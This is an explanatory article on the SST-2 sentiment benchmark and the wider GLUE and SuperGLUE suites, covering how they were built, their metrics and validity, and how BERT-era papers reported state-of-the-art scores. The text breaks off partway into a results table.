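# SST-2 and other semantic benchmarks in natural language processing: what they measure and what state-of-the-art claims based on them show

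## What a benchmark score and a state-of-the-art claim are

SST-2 is a benchmark in natural language processing, the field that builds systems to handle human language. A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled examples with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. SST-2 tests whether a system can judge if a sentence from a film review is favourable or unfavourable. Its name stands for the two-class form of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. When a system gets the best score reported so far, its makers call the result "state of the art". From 2018 onwards, many such claims rested on SST-2 and on GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks that includes it.

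### From one sentence to a score

One SST-2 sentence, labeled "positive", describes a film as "hardly a masterpiece, but it introduces viewers to a good charitable enterprise", and goes on to praise the people in it. *ZeroTuning* (2025), a study of how to improve large language models without further training, reports one model's answers to this sentence. The unmodified model answered "negative" and explained that the opening words outweighed the praise. After the researchers adjusted it, the model answered "positive". Scoring compares only the answer with the label, not the explanation, so the first answer counts as an error and the second as a success.

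Most systems with published SST-2 scores are classifiers, which return a probability for each label and no explanation. Hugging Face's *sst2 with predictions*, a file on the website of a company that hosts datasets and models, pairs SST-2 labels with one classifier's probabilities. For "contains no wit, only labored gags" the classifier gave "negative" a probability of 0.9998, and the label is indeed "negative". For a fragment about moviegoers who grumble that films are not what they were, it gave "positive" 0.97, and the label is "negative". The more probable label counts as the answer, so this confident mistake costs no more than a near coin-toss would. It is the only mistake in the first twenty entries of the file:

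accuracy = correct answers / all answers = 19 / 20 = 95%

On SST-2's test set of 1,821 sentences, 95% accuracy means about 1,730 right answers and 91 wrong ones. One more right answer adds about 0.05 percentage points.

The twenty entries would not work as a test because they include fragments from the training data, such as "of saucy". A classifier may do well on these only because it was trained on their labels. Benchmarks are therefore divided into separate parts, called splits. Hugging Face's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2* lists 67,349 training examples, 872 development examples and 1,821 test examples. During training, a program compares the system's answers with the training labels and adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to reduce the errors. Researchers use the development set to choose between versions of the system and keep the test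 set for the final score.

Choosing between versions of a system can be a substantial part of the work. To prepare a Google language model for the GLUE tasks, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, tried four learning rates for each task and kept the one that did best on the development set. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment during training. With the larger of their two models, they also restarted training several times, with the examples in a different random order and fresh random values in the final layer, and again kept the best run. The best of several development scores is partly luck, so it tends to overstate how good the system is, and a separate test set corrects for that. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), who introduced the collection in *GLUE*, set up a website for this final step. GLUE's download leaves out the test labels. Researchers upload their system's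 answers to the test sentences, and the site returns the score and a place on a public leaderboard. Devlin and colleagues submitted each of their two models once.

### Other metrics

Accuracy works well when the labels are about equally common, as in SST-2, but misleads when one label dominates. In the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), another GLUE task, a system must decide whether example sentences from linguistics publications are acceptable English. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, report that 70.5% of the sentences are labeled "acceptable". A program that always answers "acceptable" would therefore be about 70% accurate.

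Suppose a test has 100 sentences, 70 acceptable and 30 not, and a system answers "acceptable" nine times out of ten, at random. On average the result is this:

| | Label: acceptable | Label: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| System answers "acceptable" | 63 | 27 |
| System answers "unacceptable" | 7 | 3 |

Its accuracy is (63 + 3) / 100, or 66%, although the system knows nothing about grammar.

The F1 score combines precision and recall for one chosen label. Precision is the share of the system's "acceptable" answers that are right, here 63/90 = 0.70. Recall is the share of the truly acceptable sentences that the system finds, here 63/70 = 0.90.

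F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 1.26 / 1.60 = 0.79

That also looks respectable, but the F1 for the label "unacceptable" is 0.15, because the system finds only three of the thirty bad sentences. Some researchers therefore report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, which here is 0.47.

The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four cells of the table at once. With a and d for the right answers (63 and 3) and b and c for the wrong ones (27 and 7):

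Matthews correlation = (a × d − b × c) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] = (189 − 189) / 1,375 = 0

The Matthews coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the answers have no relation to the labels. Warstadt and colleagues tested a model that had learned only to tell genuine English sentences from machine-made ones. On sentences from publications outside the training set, it reached an accuracy of 0.660 but a Matthews coefficient of only 0.063. Their best model reached 0.732 and 0.281 on the same sentences, a much larger gain in the coefficient than in accuracy. GLUE uses the Matthews coefficient for CoLA, and accuracy together with F1 for its two paraphrase tasks, where the labels are also uneven.

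In one GLUE task, the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark (STS-B), a system predicts how people rated the closeness in meaning of two sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. The predictions are scored by their correlation with the ratings, not as right or wrong. Pearson correlation measures how nearly the predictions and ratings fall on a straight line, while Spearman correlation depends only on their order. If people rate four pairs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a system predicts 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, the Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is the same, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.80. The Matthews coefficient is Pearson's formula applied to two-valued labels.

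GLUE's overall score is the unweighted average of the task scores, so it mixes these scales. Wang and colleagues tested a simple system that averages word representations and ignores word order. It scored 0.0 on CoLA and 80.0 on SST-2. A perfect score on either task is 100, and blind guessing on SST-2 would score about 50. A one-point rise in the average can therefore mean different things, depending on the task that produced it.

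### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The BERT model shows how most leading systems of 2018 to 2021 got their scores. In the first of its two training stages, pretraining, Devlin and colleagues ran the model over about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, with no human labels. The main exercise was to fill in missing words. The training program picked 15% of the words and word fragments at random. It replaced most of these with a blank, so that "my dog is hairy" lost its last word. It swapped one in ten of them for a random word, giving "my dog is apple", and left one in ten unchanged so that the model had no signal of which words were being tested. The model predicted each original word from the words on both sides. In a second exercise, it received two passages and predicted whether one had followed the other in the source. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusted the model's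 parameters, which number 110 million in the smaller version of BERT.

This stage produces a network that turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The network has learned a good deal about which words go together, but it has no output for "positive" or "negative". The second stage, fine-tuning, adds one. BERT places a special marker at the start of every input, and its last layer produces a list of numbers for that marker (768 in the smaller version) that summarizes the whole input. Devlin and colleagues added a classification layer that multiplies this list by one row of weights per label and converts the results into probabilities. SST-2 has two labels, so the layer has 1,536 weights. Training on the labelled examples then adjusts these weights and all 110 million existing parameters together.

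The same pretrained model can serve many tasks because little of it has to change. BERT accepts one sentence or a pair, which covers all nine GLUE tasks. A task with three labels needs three rows of weights instead of two. One such task is MNLI, in which the system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Pretraining took four days, on 16 specialised chips for the smaller version and 64 for the larger, while fine-tuning takes at most an hour on a single cloud machine. A separate copy of the pretrained model is fine-tuned for each task. "BERT's score on SST-2" is the score of the copy trained further on film reviews, and it depends on the pretraining, the labelled examples and the choices the researchers made using the development set.

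The US defence research agency DARPA began using shared data with a hidden test portion in the late 1980s, after years of grand promises about artificial intelligence that nobody could check, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025). For sentiment, Bo Pang and Lillian Lee published collections of film-review text in 2004 and 2005, and SST was built from one of them, which had 10,662 review excerpts. When Socher and colleagues released SST in 2013, accuracy on single sentences had not passed 80% for several years, and their own model reached 85.4%. GLUE was released in 2018 to test systems across several tasks and kinds of text. BERT-type systems soon scored so high on it that a harder successor, SuperGLUE, appeared in 2019. General-purpose large language models can now classify sentiment from an instruction alone. The review *Sentiment Analysis on Movie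 Reviews* (2026) cites a comparison on 26 datasets in which such models did adequately on simple sentiment tasks, did worse than smaller fine-tuned models on complex ones, and did better than them when labelled examples were scarce. The review's comparisons include GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old.

### Three claims in one phrase

"State of the art on SST-2" can mean that a system scored higher on these sentences than any earlier system. A reader may also take it to mean that the system is better at judging sentiment, or that it will do better on other text, such as company reports. The three claims need different evidence.

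Published result tables settle whether a system has the highest reported score, but people usually also mean that it would win on new sentences from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this step generalization and give three conditions that are enough to justify it: the system must be independent of the test examples, the examples must be a random sample from one source, and there must be enough of them. Leaked test data breaks the first condition. Statistical tests show whether SST-2's 1,821 test sentences are enough to separate two systems. Repeated training runs show how far a score moves when only the random seed changes, the number that sets the random choices made in training. Such checks are rare. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates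 or statistical tests to compare results. Most of those benchmarks are newer than GLUE, so leaving out these checks remained common after the BERT era.

The claim about judging sentiment depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability it stands for. Bean and colleagues separate the phenomenon being studied, the task that represents it, the metric, and the claim drawn from the result. In SST-2 the phenomenon is the judgement of sentiment, and the task is to put one of two labels on a sentence from a film review. SST-2 leaves out the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the original data, so a system can improve on the task without getting better at recognising that a sentence expresses no opinion. Human scores on the same sentences, audits of the labels, and tests that rewrite the sentences are all relevant to the claim about judging sentiment.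 *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities.

The claim that a benchmark score carries over to other text has practical consequences. *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration* (2026) applies a BERT model, fine-tuned on SST, to what people say in psychotherapy sessions. The researchers describe the model's high SST-2 accuracy as "an important validation that the model is directionally accurate". That accuracy was measured on film critics' sentences, and only labelled remarks from therapy could show whether it holds for patients. Direct evidence on such claims comes from trials on specialised text and from comparisons of systems' general scores with their results in particular fields.

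A state-of-the-art claim may still hold on new text if it is read only as a claim about rank, because systems can keep their order when their scores fall. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the image benchmark ImageNet, which other researchers rebuilt by following the original procedure. Systems did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (2026) reports a similar result for four BERT-type models trained to detect biased sentences in one collection of news text and then tested on another. Each lost 15 to 21 points of macro-F1, and their order did not change. This result is weak evidence that two leaderboard entries a few tenths of a point apart would keep their order, because it covers only four models and the best scored 16 points above the worst on the second collection.

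## How SST-2 and the GLUE tasks were built and what they measure

SST-2 is a reduced version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences stored with their grammatical structure, which linguists draw as a tree. Socher and colleagues built the treebank to study how a sentence's sentiment develops from its words and phrases, so they needed labels for the parts of each sentence as well as the whole.

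### From film reviews to labelled phrases

The Stanford team started with Pang and Lee's excerpts from reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, a website that gathers film reviews. Half of the excerpts counted as positive and half as negative. Pang and Lee had put the text in lower case, so the team went back to the website to recover the capital letters. They deleted leftover web formatting and sentences that were not in English. Then they ran the Stanford Parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, over the excerpts. The parser split about 1,100 of them into two or more sentences, so the 10,662 excerpts became 11,855 sentences.

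Each tree joins words and phrases two at a time into longer phrases, until one phrase covers the whole sentence. In "not very good", "very" and "good" form a phrase, and "not" then joins it. This gives five phrases to label, because each word also counts as a phrase. The collection contains 215,154 different phrases, about 18 per sentence.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled every phrase. Three people judged each one, for a total of about 645,000 judgements. They rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions, which started at neutral and ran from "very negative" to "very positive". The phrases came in random order from the whole collection, without their surrounding sentences, so that the rest of a sentence could not influence a phrase's label.

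The workers rated most short phrases neutral, and stronger sentiment was more common in longer phrases. They mostly stopped the slider at one of five marks: negative, somewhat negative, neutral, somewhat positive or positive. They rarely used the extremes or the space between marks. Socher and colleagues therefore merged the 25 positions into five classes, which are the labels of SST-5.

One sentence in their paper, about a film that "doesn't care about" cleverness, wit "or any other kind of intelligent humor", shows why they labelled every phrase. Almost every word with any sentiment is favourable, yet the sentence is unfavourable. A model trained only on the whole sentence's label learns to associate these words together with "negative", but gets no information about which word is responsible. Phrase labels mark "intelligent humor" as positive and show that the sentence turns negative when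 "doesn't" is combined with the rest.

Socher and colleagues tested this on 21 positive sentences and their negated versions. A classifier that counts words and word pairs changed its answer from positive to negative for 4 of the 21 (19%). Their own model, which works up the tree phrase by phrase, did so for 15 (71%). Both models had trained on the new labels, so in this small sample the labels alone were not enough to handle negation, and a model also needed a way to use the structure.

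Negating an unfavourable sentence has a different effect. "The movie was not terrible" means that the film was better than terrible, but not that it was good, so an accurate label for the sentence lies near the middle of the scale.

### From five classes to two

To make SST-2, Socher and colleagues merged the two negative classes, merged the two positive ones and removed the neutral sentences. The numbers are:

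| | Training | Development | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences (SST-5) | 8,544 | 1,101 | 2,210 | 11,855 |
| Neutral sentences removed | 1,624 | 229 | 389 | 2,242 |
| Sentences left (SST-2) | 6,920 | 872 | 1,821 | 9,613 |

The removed sentences make up 2,242 / 11,855, or 19%, of the collection.

The two-class task is easier than the five-class one, but only partly because random guessing is right more often with two classes. Socher and colleagues tested a model that averages word representations, so it uses only which words occur in a sentence. It classified 80.1% of the SST-2 test sentences correctly and 32.7% of the SST-5 ones. Their own model, which also uses sentence structure, reached 85.4% and 45.7%, a gain of about 5 points with two classes and 13 with five. Much of what SST was built to study therefore has little effect on an SST-2 score.

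Removing neutral sentences also removes some of the cases that make negation difficult. If the workers rated a "not terrible" sentence neutral, it is missing from SST-2. If they rated it slightly positive or slightly negative, it has the same label as an enthusiastic or a scathing review.

### Phrases in GLUE's training data

Wang and colleagues wrote that they "use only sentence-level labels" for SST-2 in GLUE. But their table of tasks lists 67,000 training examples for SST-2, nearly ten times the 6,920 sentences that Socher and colleagues set aside for training.

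GLUE's SST-2 training set includes labelled phrases, such as "of saucy", as well as whole sentences. The first hundred rows of a copy on Hugging Face also contain the single words "heroes", "sharply" and "generates". GLUE's development and test sets are exactly the size of the original sets of whole sentences, so Wang and colleagues' description of the examples as sentences fits only the data used for evaluation. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, also distributes GLUE with the same description. Hugging Face describes each SST-2 entry as a "complete sentence expressing an opinion about a film", but its sample is the phrase "hide new secretions from the parental units".

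The rows are not independent of one another either. One positive example recommends seeing a film for the actress Karen Black, who plays a conspiracy theorist. Another row, labeled negative, contains only the words "as a fringe feminist conspiracy theorist" from the same sentence. Many opinions appear in several rows, so the dataset contains fewer than 67,349 separate opinions about films.

Training on phrases and testing on sentences was an established practice. *Learning to Embed Sentences Using Attentive Recursive Trees* (2018) describes it and cites earlier work for it. But researchers have not agreed on one training set. *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (2023) lists two common versions, one with the 6,920 sentences and one with 98,794 non-neutral phrases. Researchers at OpenAI counted 76,961 labels with phrases included, and trained on the 6,920 sentences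 alone. The phrase counts probably differ partly because some phrases occur in several reviews, and one team may count them once while another counts them every time. The person who uploaded OpenAI's version to Hugging Face warns users not to compare scores on it with scores on GLUE's SST-2.

The choice of training set can change a score by more than the margin of many claimed records. *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019) compares two copies of BERT on the five-class task. The one trained on sentences reached 53.0%, and the one trained on 155,019 phrases reached 55.1%. On a separate set of difficult sentences, phrase training helped greatly with negation and with words that strengthen or weaken an opinion, but it made results on irony worse. These gains fit Socher and colleagues' reason for labelling phrases. Even when the test sentences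 are identical, two SST-2 scores are comparable only if the systems had the same training data.

### What the labels record

Pang and Lee took each label from the full review, so it reflects whether the critic meant to recommend the film overall. The SST label for the same text reflects how three people who had not seen the review reacted to the words on their own.

The writer's label and the reader's label often differ. All of Pang and Lee's excerpts had positive or negative labels, but 19% of the SST sentences came out neutral when readers labeled them, and Socher and colleagues remark that readers could consider many of the sentences neutral. Splitting the excerpts may account for some of this, since a critic can put the plot in one sentence and the verdict in the next. Researchers still use both sets of labels, and often report results on both SST-2 and Pang and Lee's version, which they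 call MR, for "movie reviews". SST-2 measures agreement with the reader's label, which is not the one a film distributor needs to count the critics who liked a film.

Because the workers saw phrases without context, some labels reflect how pleasant the words are rather than an opinion of a film. In the training rows on Hugging Face, "heroes" is labelled positive, while "the horrors" and "a depressed fifteen-year-old's suicidal poetry" are labelled negative. A good film may contain any of these. The effect on scores is probably modest because the test set has only whole sentences, which usually express a view. A model trained on such phrases may still learn to treat grim subject matter as disapproval.

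The labels also do not record what an opinion is about. One positive example praises an actor for "a superb performance in an admittedly middling film". The label is right for the actor but doubtful for the film. A negative example calls the recording industry a "corporate circus", which criticizes the industry and is perhaps a reason to see the film. Mixed opinions must be labeled positive or negative, and the label does not show how close the decision was.

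The largest omission from SST-2 for practical use is neutral text. A system trained on SST-2 will label a sentence that only gives a release date as either positive or negative. Including neutral text makes the task much harder. Socher and colleagues reported in 2013 that accuracy on short Twitter messages was often below 60% when a neutral class was included.

SST-2 also presents each sentence without its surrounding text, so a system cannot use the previous sentence to recognise sarcasm or to find out what "it" refers to. All the sentences are in English and come from film reviews, where words such as "predictable" and "unbelievable" can have different connotations than in a report on a company or a machine.

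### The other eight GLUE tasks

Wang and colleagues built GLUE's nine tasks from existing datasets. The table lists the eight tasks other than SST-2, with test set sizes from Hugging Face.

| Task | Input | Label | Source text | Metric | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) | One sentence | Acceptable English or not | Linguistics books and articles | Matthews correlation | 1,063 |
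| MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) | Two sentences | Same meaning or not | Online news | Accuracy and F1 | 1,725 |
| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Two questions | Same meaning or not | Quora, a question-and-answer website | Accuracy and F1 | 390,965 |
| STS-B (Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark) | Two sentences | Similarity from 0 to 5 | Headlines, captions and entailment data | Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1,379 |
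| MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) | Two sentences | The second follows, contradicts the first, or neither | Ten sources, including speech, fiction and government reports | Accuracy | 9,796 matched; 9,847 mismatched |
| QNLI (question-answering inference) | A question and a sentence | The sentence contains the answer or not | Wikipedia | Accuracy | 5,463 |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Two sentences | The second follows or not | News and Wikipedia | Accuracy | 3,000 |
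| WNLI (Winograd inference) | A text with a pronoun, and a sentence that replaces the pronoun | The second follows or not | Fiction | Accuracy | 146 |

Wang and colleagues give the STS-B scale as 1 to 5, but the ratings in the data start at 0. "Matched" test examples in MNLI come from the same kinds of text as the training data, and "mismatched" ones from other kinds.

STS-B gives the pair "A plane is taking off" and "An air plane is taking off" the top score of 5. In an MRPC pair labeled "equivalent", both sentences report that a man named Amrozi accused his brother of distorting his evidence. Both also mention that he called his brother "the witness", one in the middle and the other at the start. An entailment example from RTE pairs the headline "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet" with "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq". The second does not follow from the first,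 although it repeats seven of its nine words. A system that relies on shared words would get the plane pair right and the RTE pair wrong.

QNLI is one of two entailment tasks adapted from other tasks. It comes from a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, in which a system originally had to find the exact answer. Wang and colleagues paired each question with single sentences from its paragraph, and the system now decides whether the sentence contains the answer. They kept pairs in which a wrong sentence looks similar to the question, because otherwise a system could do the task by counting shared words. They replaced an early release of QNLI because a flaw made the task easier than they had intended.

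WNLI is based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In one example, someone sticks a pin through a carrot, and "When I pulled the pin out, it had a hole". The model must decide whether it follows that the carrot had a hole, which it does. WNLI has only 635 training examples, and some of its development examples reuse a training sentence with the opposite label, so a model that memorises the training set does worse than chance. One of Wang and colleagues' models scored 9.9% on the development set, where random guessing would score about 50%. On the test set, 65% of the examples are labelled "does not follow", and none of their systems beat always giving that answer.

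Because the test sets differ in size, one answer is worth 0.7 points of accuracy on WNLI, 0.05 on SST-2 and less than 0.001 on QQP. GLUE gives the three tasks equal weight.

### SuperGLUE

By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4 overall on GLUE, above the estimated 87.1 for people without special training. To build SuperGLUE, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) kept the two GLUE tasks they considered hardest, RTE and the Winograd puzzles, and asked other researchers to propose new ones. They received about 30 proposals, tested the candidates on people and on a BERT-type model, and rejected tasks that were too hard for people without long training or too easy for the model.

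SuperGLUE has eight tasks. GLUE uses only single sentences and sentence pairs, while SuperGLUE also includes questions about whole paragraphs. In one task, a system reads about a birthday party that a sick friend at first declines to attend. All five friends then turn up, and the system judges whether she recovered. In another, the system picks the more likely cause of an event. For "My body cast a shadow over the grass", the choices are that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass. In a third, it decides whether a word has the same sense in two places, such as "board" in "room and board" and in a sentence about boards nailed across windows. The team's best system averaged 71.5, and people averaged 89.8.

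SuperGLUE has no sentiment task. The team also excluded tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as reading medical notes or scientific papers, because they wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do. This made it easier to compare systems with people, but it also means that a high SuperGLUE score is not direct evidence that a system can handle specialised text. Some of the test sets are small, with 146 examples for the Winograd puzzles and 250 for one of the entailment tasks, so although the tasks are harder than GLUE's, they do not always measure performance more precisely.

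### Whether the tasks stand for sentiment and language understanding

GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation. Wang and colleagues observed that a person who knows a language can use it for any task, while most systems of the time did one task and struggled with unfamiliar text. They wanted a test that rewards knowledge shared between tasks. They chose existing datasets because researchers already accepted them as challenging and interesting, and they looked for variety in text type, training set size and difficulty. An earlier collection, SentEval, had many tasks close to sentiment analysis and some that were nearly solved, so GLUE has just one sentiment task. Wang and colleagues deliberately included small training sets because they expected a system trained from scratch on a few hundred examples to do badly, and one with knowledge from elsewhere to do better.

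BERT's success bore out that part of the design. A good GLUE score is reasonable evidence that what a model learned in pretraining carries over to several small English tasks. Critics of GLUE accept that a benchmark can measure this kind of transfer, but they object to the word "general".

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare GLUE to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that supposedly contains everything in the world, with rooms such as "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall". They argue that GLUE's tasks are a similar assortment. A test of language understanding, in their view, would take its tasks from a theory of what understanding consists of, but in practice researchers use what is easily available.

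They also compare GLUE with the older shared tests that DARPA sponsored in speech recognition and machine translation. Those tests had public training data and a neutral scorer, an arrangement known as the Common Task Framework. GLUE's website is also a neutral scorer. But transcribing speech is a job that people want done, so anyone can check whether the test resembles the job. "Language understanding" is not a job in that sense, so there is nothing comparable to check GLUE against. Raji and colleagues do not deny that such benchmarks are useful, but they object to presenting them as measures of general ability.

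Wang and colleagues gave their criteria for choosing the tasks, which were difficulty, variety, availability and acceptance by other researchers, so the charge that the choice was arbitrary is partly unfair. But the critics are right that none of these criteria concerns which abilities make up understanding. The nine tasks also cover a narrow range. In seven of them, a system must judge how two pieces of text relate to each other, and four of those seven are forms of entailment. No task requires a system to write anything, follow a conversation or read a long document.

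Wang and colleagues' results are relevant to whether the nine tasks measure one ability. Two of their systems had almost the same average score. One was trained separately for each task and used ELMo, pretrained word representations released shortly before BERT. The other, GenSen, converts each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers.

| System | CoLA | SST-2 | STS-B (Pearson) | RTE | GLUE average |
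|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models with ELMo | 35.0 | 90.2 | 64.0 | 50.1 | 66.4 |
| GenSen | 7.7 | 83.1 | 79.3 | 59.2 | 66.2 |

The first was much better at judging grammar and sentiment, and the second at judging similarity and entailment. They suit different purposes, but their averages would give a reader no reason to choose between them. Both were weak by later standards, and stronger systems may perform more evenly across tasks. For these two, at least, the overall score did not measure a single ability to understand language.

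GLUE's way of choosing material is still common. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 12.3% drew only on datasets that were easy to obtain. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence that the test measures what its makers say it does. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, so small differences between these percentages mean little. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define what they are measuring, list what they leave out, score separate abilities separately, and explain the weaknesses of any reused data.

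SST-2 has good face validity, meaning that it looks like a measure of sentiment, because the task is to judge whether a reviewer's sentence is favourable. Its content validity, meaning how well it covers the important parts of sentiment, is weaker because it leaves out neutral text, mixed opinions and the target of the opinion. A film website that has already filtered out plot summaries could still reasonably rely on SST-2 accuracy, but a bank that wants to sort news stories could not, because most of the stories may contain no opinion.

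Researchers can check a benchmark's convergent and discriminant validity by comparing its scores with scores on other tests. If SST-2 measures sentiment, systems that do well on it should also do well on other sentiment tests, and the link with unrelated tests should be weaker. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. MR is a poor test to compare with SST-2 because it uses the same film reviews, so a system could do well on both by learning how critics write. A sentiment test on tweets or company reports that keeps neutral sentences would be more informative.

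## How BERT and its successors reported their results

In October 2018 Devlin and colleagues reported that both versions of BERT "outperform all systems on all tasks by a substantial margin" on GLUE. Their test scores support this for most tasks, but only weakly for SST-2. The best earlier SST-2 score was 93.2. BERT-base, the smaller model, scored 93.5, and BERT-large scored 94.9. On 1,821 test sentences, those gains come to about 5 and 31 more correct answers.

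### BERT's table of test scores

The entailment tasks in the same table show much larger gains:

| Task | Best earlier score | BERT-base | BERT-large | Extra right answers, BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.2 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 31 of 1,821 |
| MNLI (matched) | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 451 of 9,796 |
| QNLI | 87.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 | 290 of 5,463 |
| RTE | 61.7 | 66.4 | 70.1 | 252 of 3,000 |

SST-2 had less room for improvement than the other tasks, so the share of remaining errors each model removed is a fairer measure. BERT-large cut the error rate on SST-2 from 6.8% to 5.1%, removing a quarter of the errors, and it removed about the same share on MNLI (26%) and RTE (22%). By this measure, "a substantial margin" reasonably describes BERT-large's improvement. BERT-base removed only 4% of the errors on SST-2, a difference of five sentences, and the table has no margin of error to show whether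 that could be chance.

The size of BERT's gain on SST-2 also depends on which earlier system it is compared with. The best earlier score, 93.2, came from a system older than OpenAI's GPT, which had the best average GLUE score before BERT but scored only 91.3 on SST-2. BERT-large therefore gained 1.7 points over the best earlier score and 3.6 over GPT. Devlin and colleagues measured their average gains, 4.5 points for BERT-base and 7.0 for BERT-large, against GPT. CoLA (the grammar task) and RTE account for almost half of the 7.0.

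Devlin and colleagues obtained their test scores carefully, making their choices on the development sets and submitting each model once. Neither the BERT-base nor the BERT-large entry combined several models. The comparison between the two sizes is less fair, because they restarted training several times only for BERT-large. They did this because training was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so it probably had little effect on SST-2, which has 67,349 training examples.

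"BERT: Pre-training of Deep Bidirectional Transformers for Language Understanding" attributes most of BERT's improvement to reading in both directions and to its two pretraining tasks, filling in masked words and judging whether one passage follows another. To test this, the paper compares BERT-base with reduced versions, each pretrained separately, on development data only. Without the passage task, accuracy fell from 88.4 to 84.9 on QNLI but only from 92.7 to 92.6 on SST-2, a difference of one sentence out of 872. A version that also read only from left to right lost a further 9 points on MRPC, a paraphrase task, but only half a point on SST-2. The SST-2 results therefore provide almost no evidence for or against the paper's explanation.

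SST-2 scores rose with model size. When Devlin and colleagues went from 3 layers to 24 and made each layer wider, the average development score over five runs rose from 88.4 to 93.7. Most of that gain came between the 3-layer model and the one the size of BERT-base, which scored 92.9 in this experiment.

### Several averages for one model

The BERT paper's abstract gives BERT-large's GLUE score as 80.5, while the paper's table gives its average as 82.1. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the two averages treat the tasks differently.

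Where a task has two scores, the official calculation averages them before it averages the nine tasks. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, a study of how well people do on GLUE, list both scores for each such task. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same, BERT-large had an accuracy of 89.3 and an F1 of 72.1, so the task counts as 80.7. With the tasks in the order CoLA, SST-2, MRPC, STS-B, QQP, MNLI, QNLI, RTE and WNLI, the official calculation is:

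(60.5 + 94.9 + 87.35 + 87.05 + 80.7 + 86.3 + 92.7 + 70.1 + 65.1) / 9 = 724.7 / 9 = 80.5

BERT's score of 65.1 on WNLI, the pronoun puzzles, involved no language understanding. Devlin and colleagues submitted the more common answer for every example because no trained system had done better than that. WNLI still contributed 7.2 of the 80.5 points in BERT's overall GLUE score.

Their table changes the calculation in three ways:

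- It leaves out WNLI, which raises the average to 82.45.
- It uses one metric per task, which lowers it to 81.55, mainly because QQP now counts as 72.1.
- It counts the matched and mismatched MNLI scores as two separate tasks, which brings it to 82.1.

In their note to the table, Devlin and colleagues mention only the missing WNLI. Baevski, Edunov and colleagues followed the same format in *Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks* (2019), but they also list the missing metrics and warn that such an average is not comparable with the official one. They report an average of 81.9 for BERT-large because they used its QNLI score from before GLUE replaced that test set. *DeBERTa* (2020), which introduced a later BERT-type model, reports 84.05 for BERT-large, averaged over eight tasks on development data, with accuracy in place of F1 for the paraphrase tasks.

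BERT-large thus has four published averages between 80.5 and 84.05, a wider spread than many of the gains later papers claimed. Copying mistakes add small discrepancies. *DeBERTa* lists RoBERTa's QNLI score as 93.9 instead of the 94.7 reported in *RoBERTa* (2019), which lowers RoBERTa's average by 0.1.

SST-2 has little influence on any of these figures. One point on SST-2, about 18 sentences, moves the official average by 1/9 of a point, or 0.11. A perfect SST-2 score would have raised BERT-large's average by only 0.57. *State-of-the-Art*, an essay on benchmarking culture, calls the unweighted average somewhat arbitrary.

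The average also hides changes in how researchers approached the tasks. RoBERTa's official score in July 2019 was 88.5, 8.0 points above BERT-large. WNLI contributed about 2.7 of those points, QNLI 0.7 and SST-2 0.2. For WNLI, RoBERTa's developers used a reformatted version of the data that marks the pronoun and the phrase it might refer to. For QNLI, leading entries had begun to compare a question's candidate answers with one another instead of judging each sentence alone. *RoBERTa* describes this as a much simpler task that is not directly comparable with BERT's.

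### SST-2 scores after BERT

Several systems passed BERT-large on SST-2 within a year. XLNet (2019) learns to predict words in many different orders. RoBERTa kept BERT's design and main pretraining task but trained for longer on more text. ALBERT (2019) reuses the same parameters in every layer. T5, from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), writes out its answer as text. DeBERTa represents each word's content and position separately.

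The papers on BERT and its successors report some scores from the development set and others from the test set. Many of the test scores come from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several trained models.

| System | Date | Development score, single model | Test score | Type of test entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | October 2018 | 93.2 | 94.9 | Single model |
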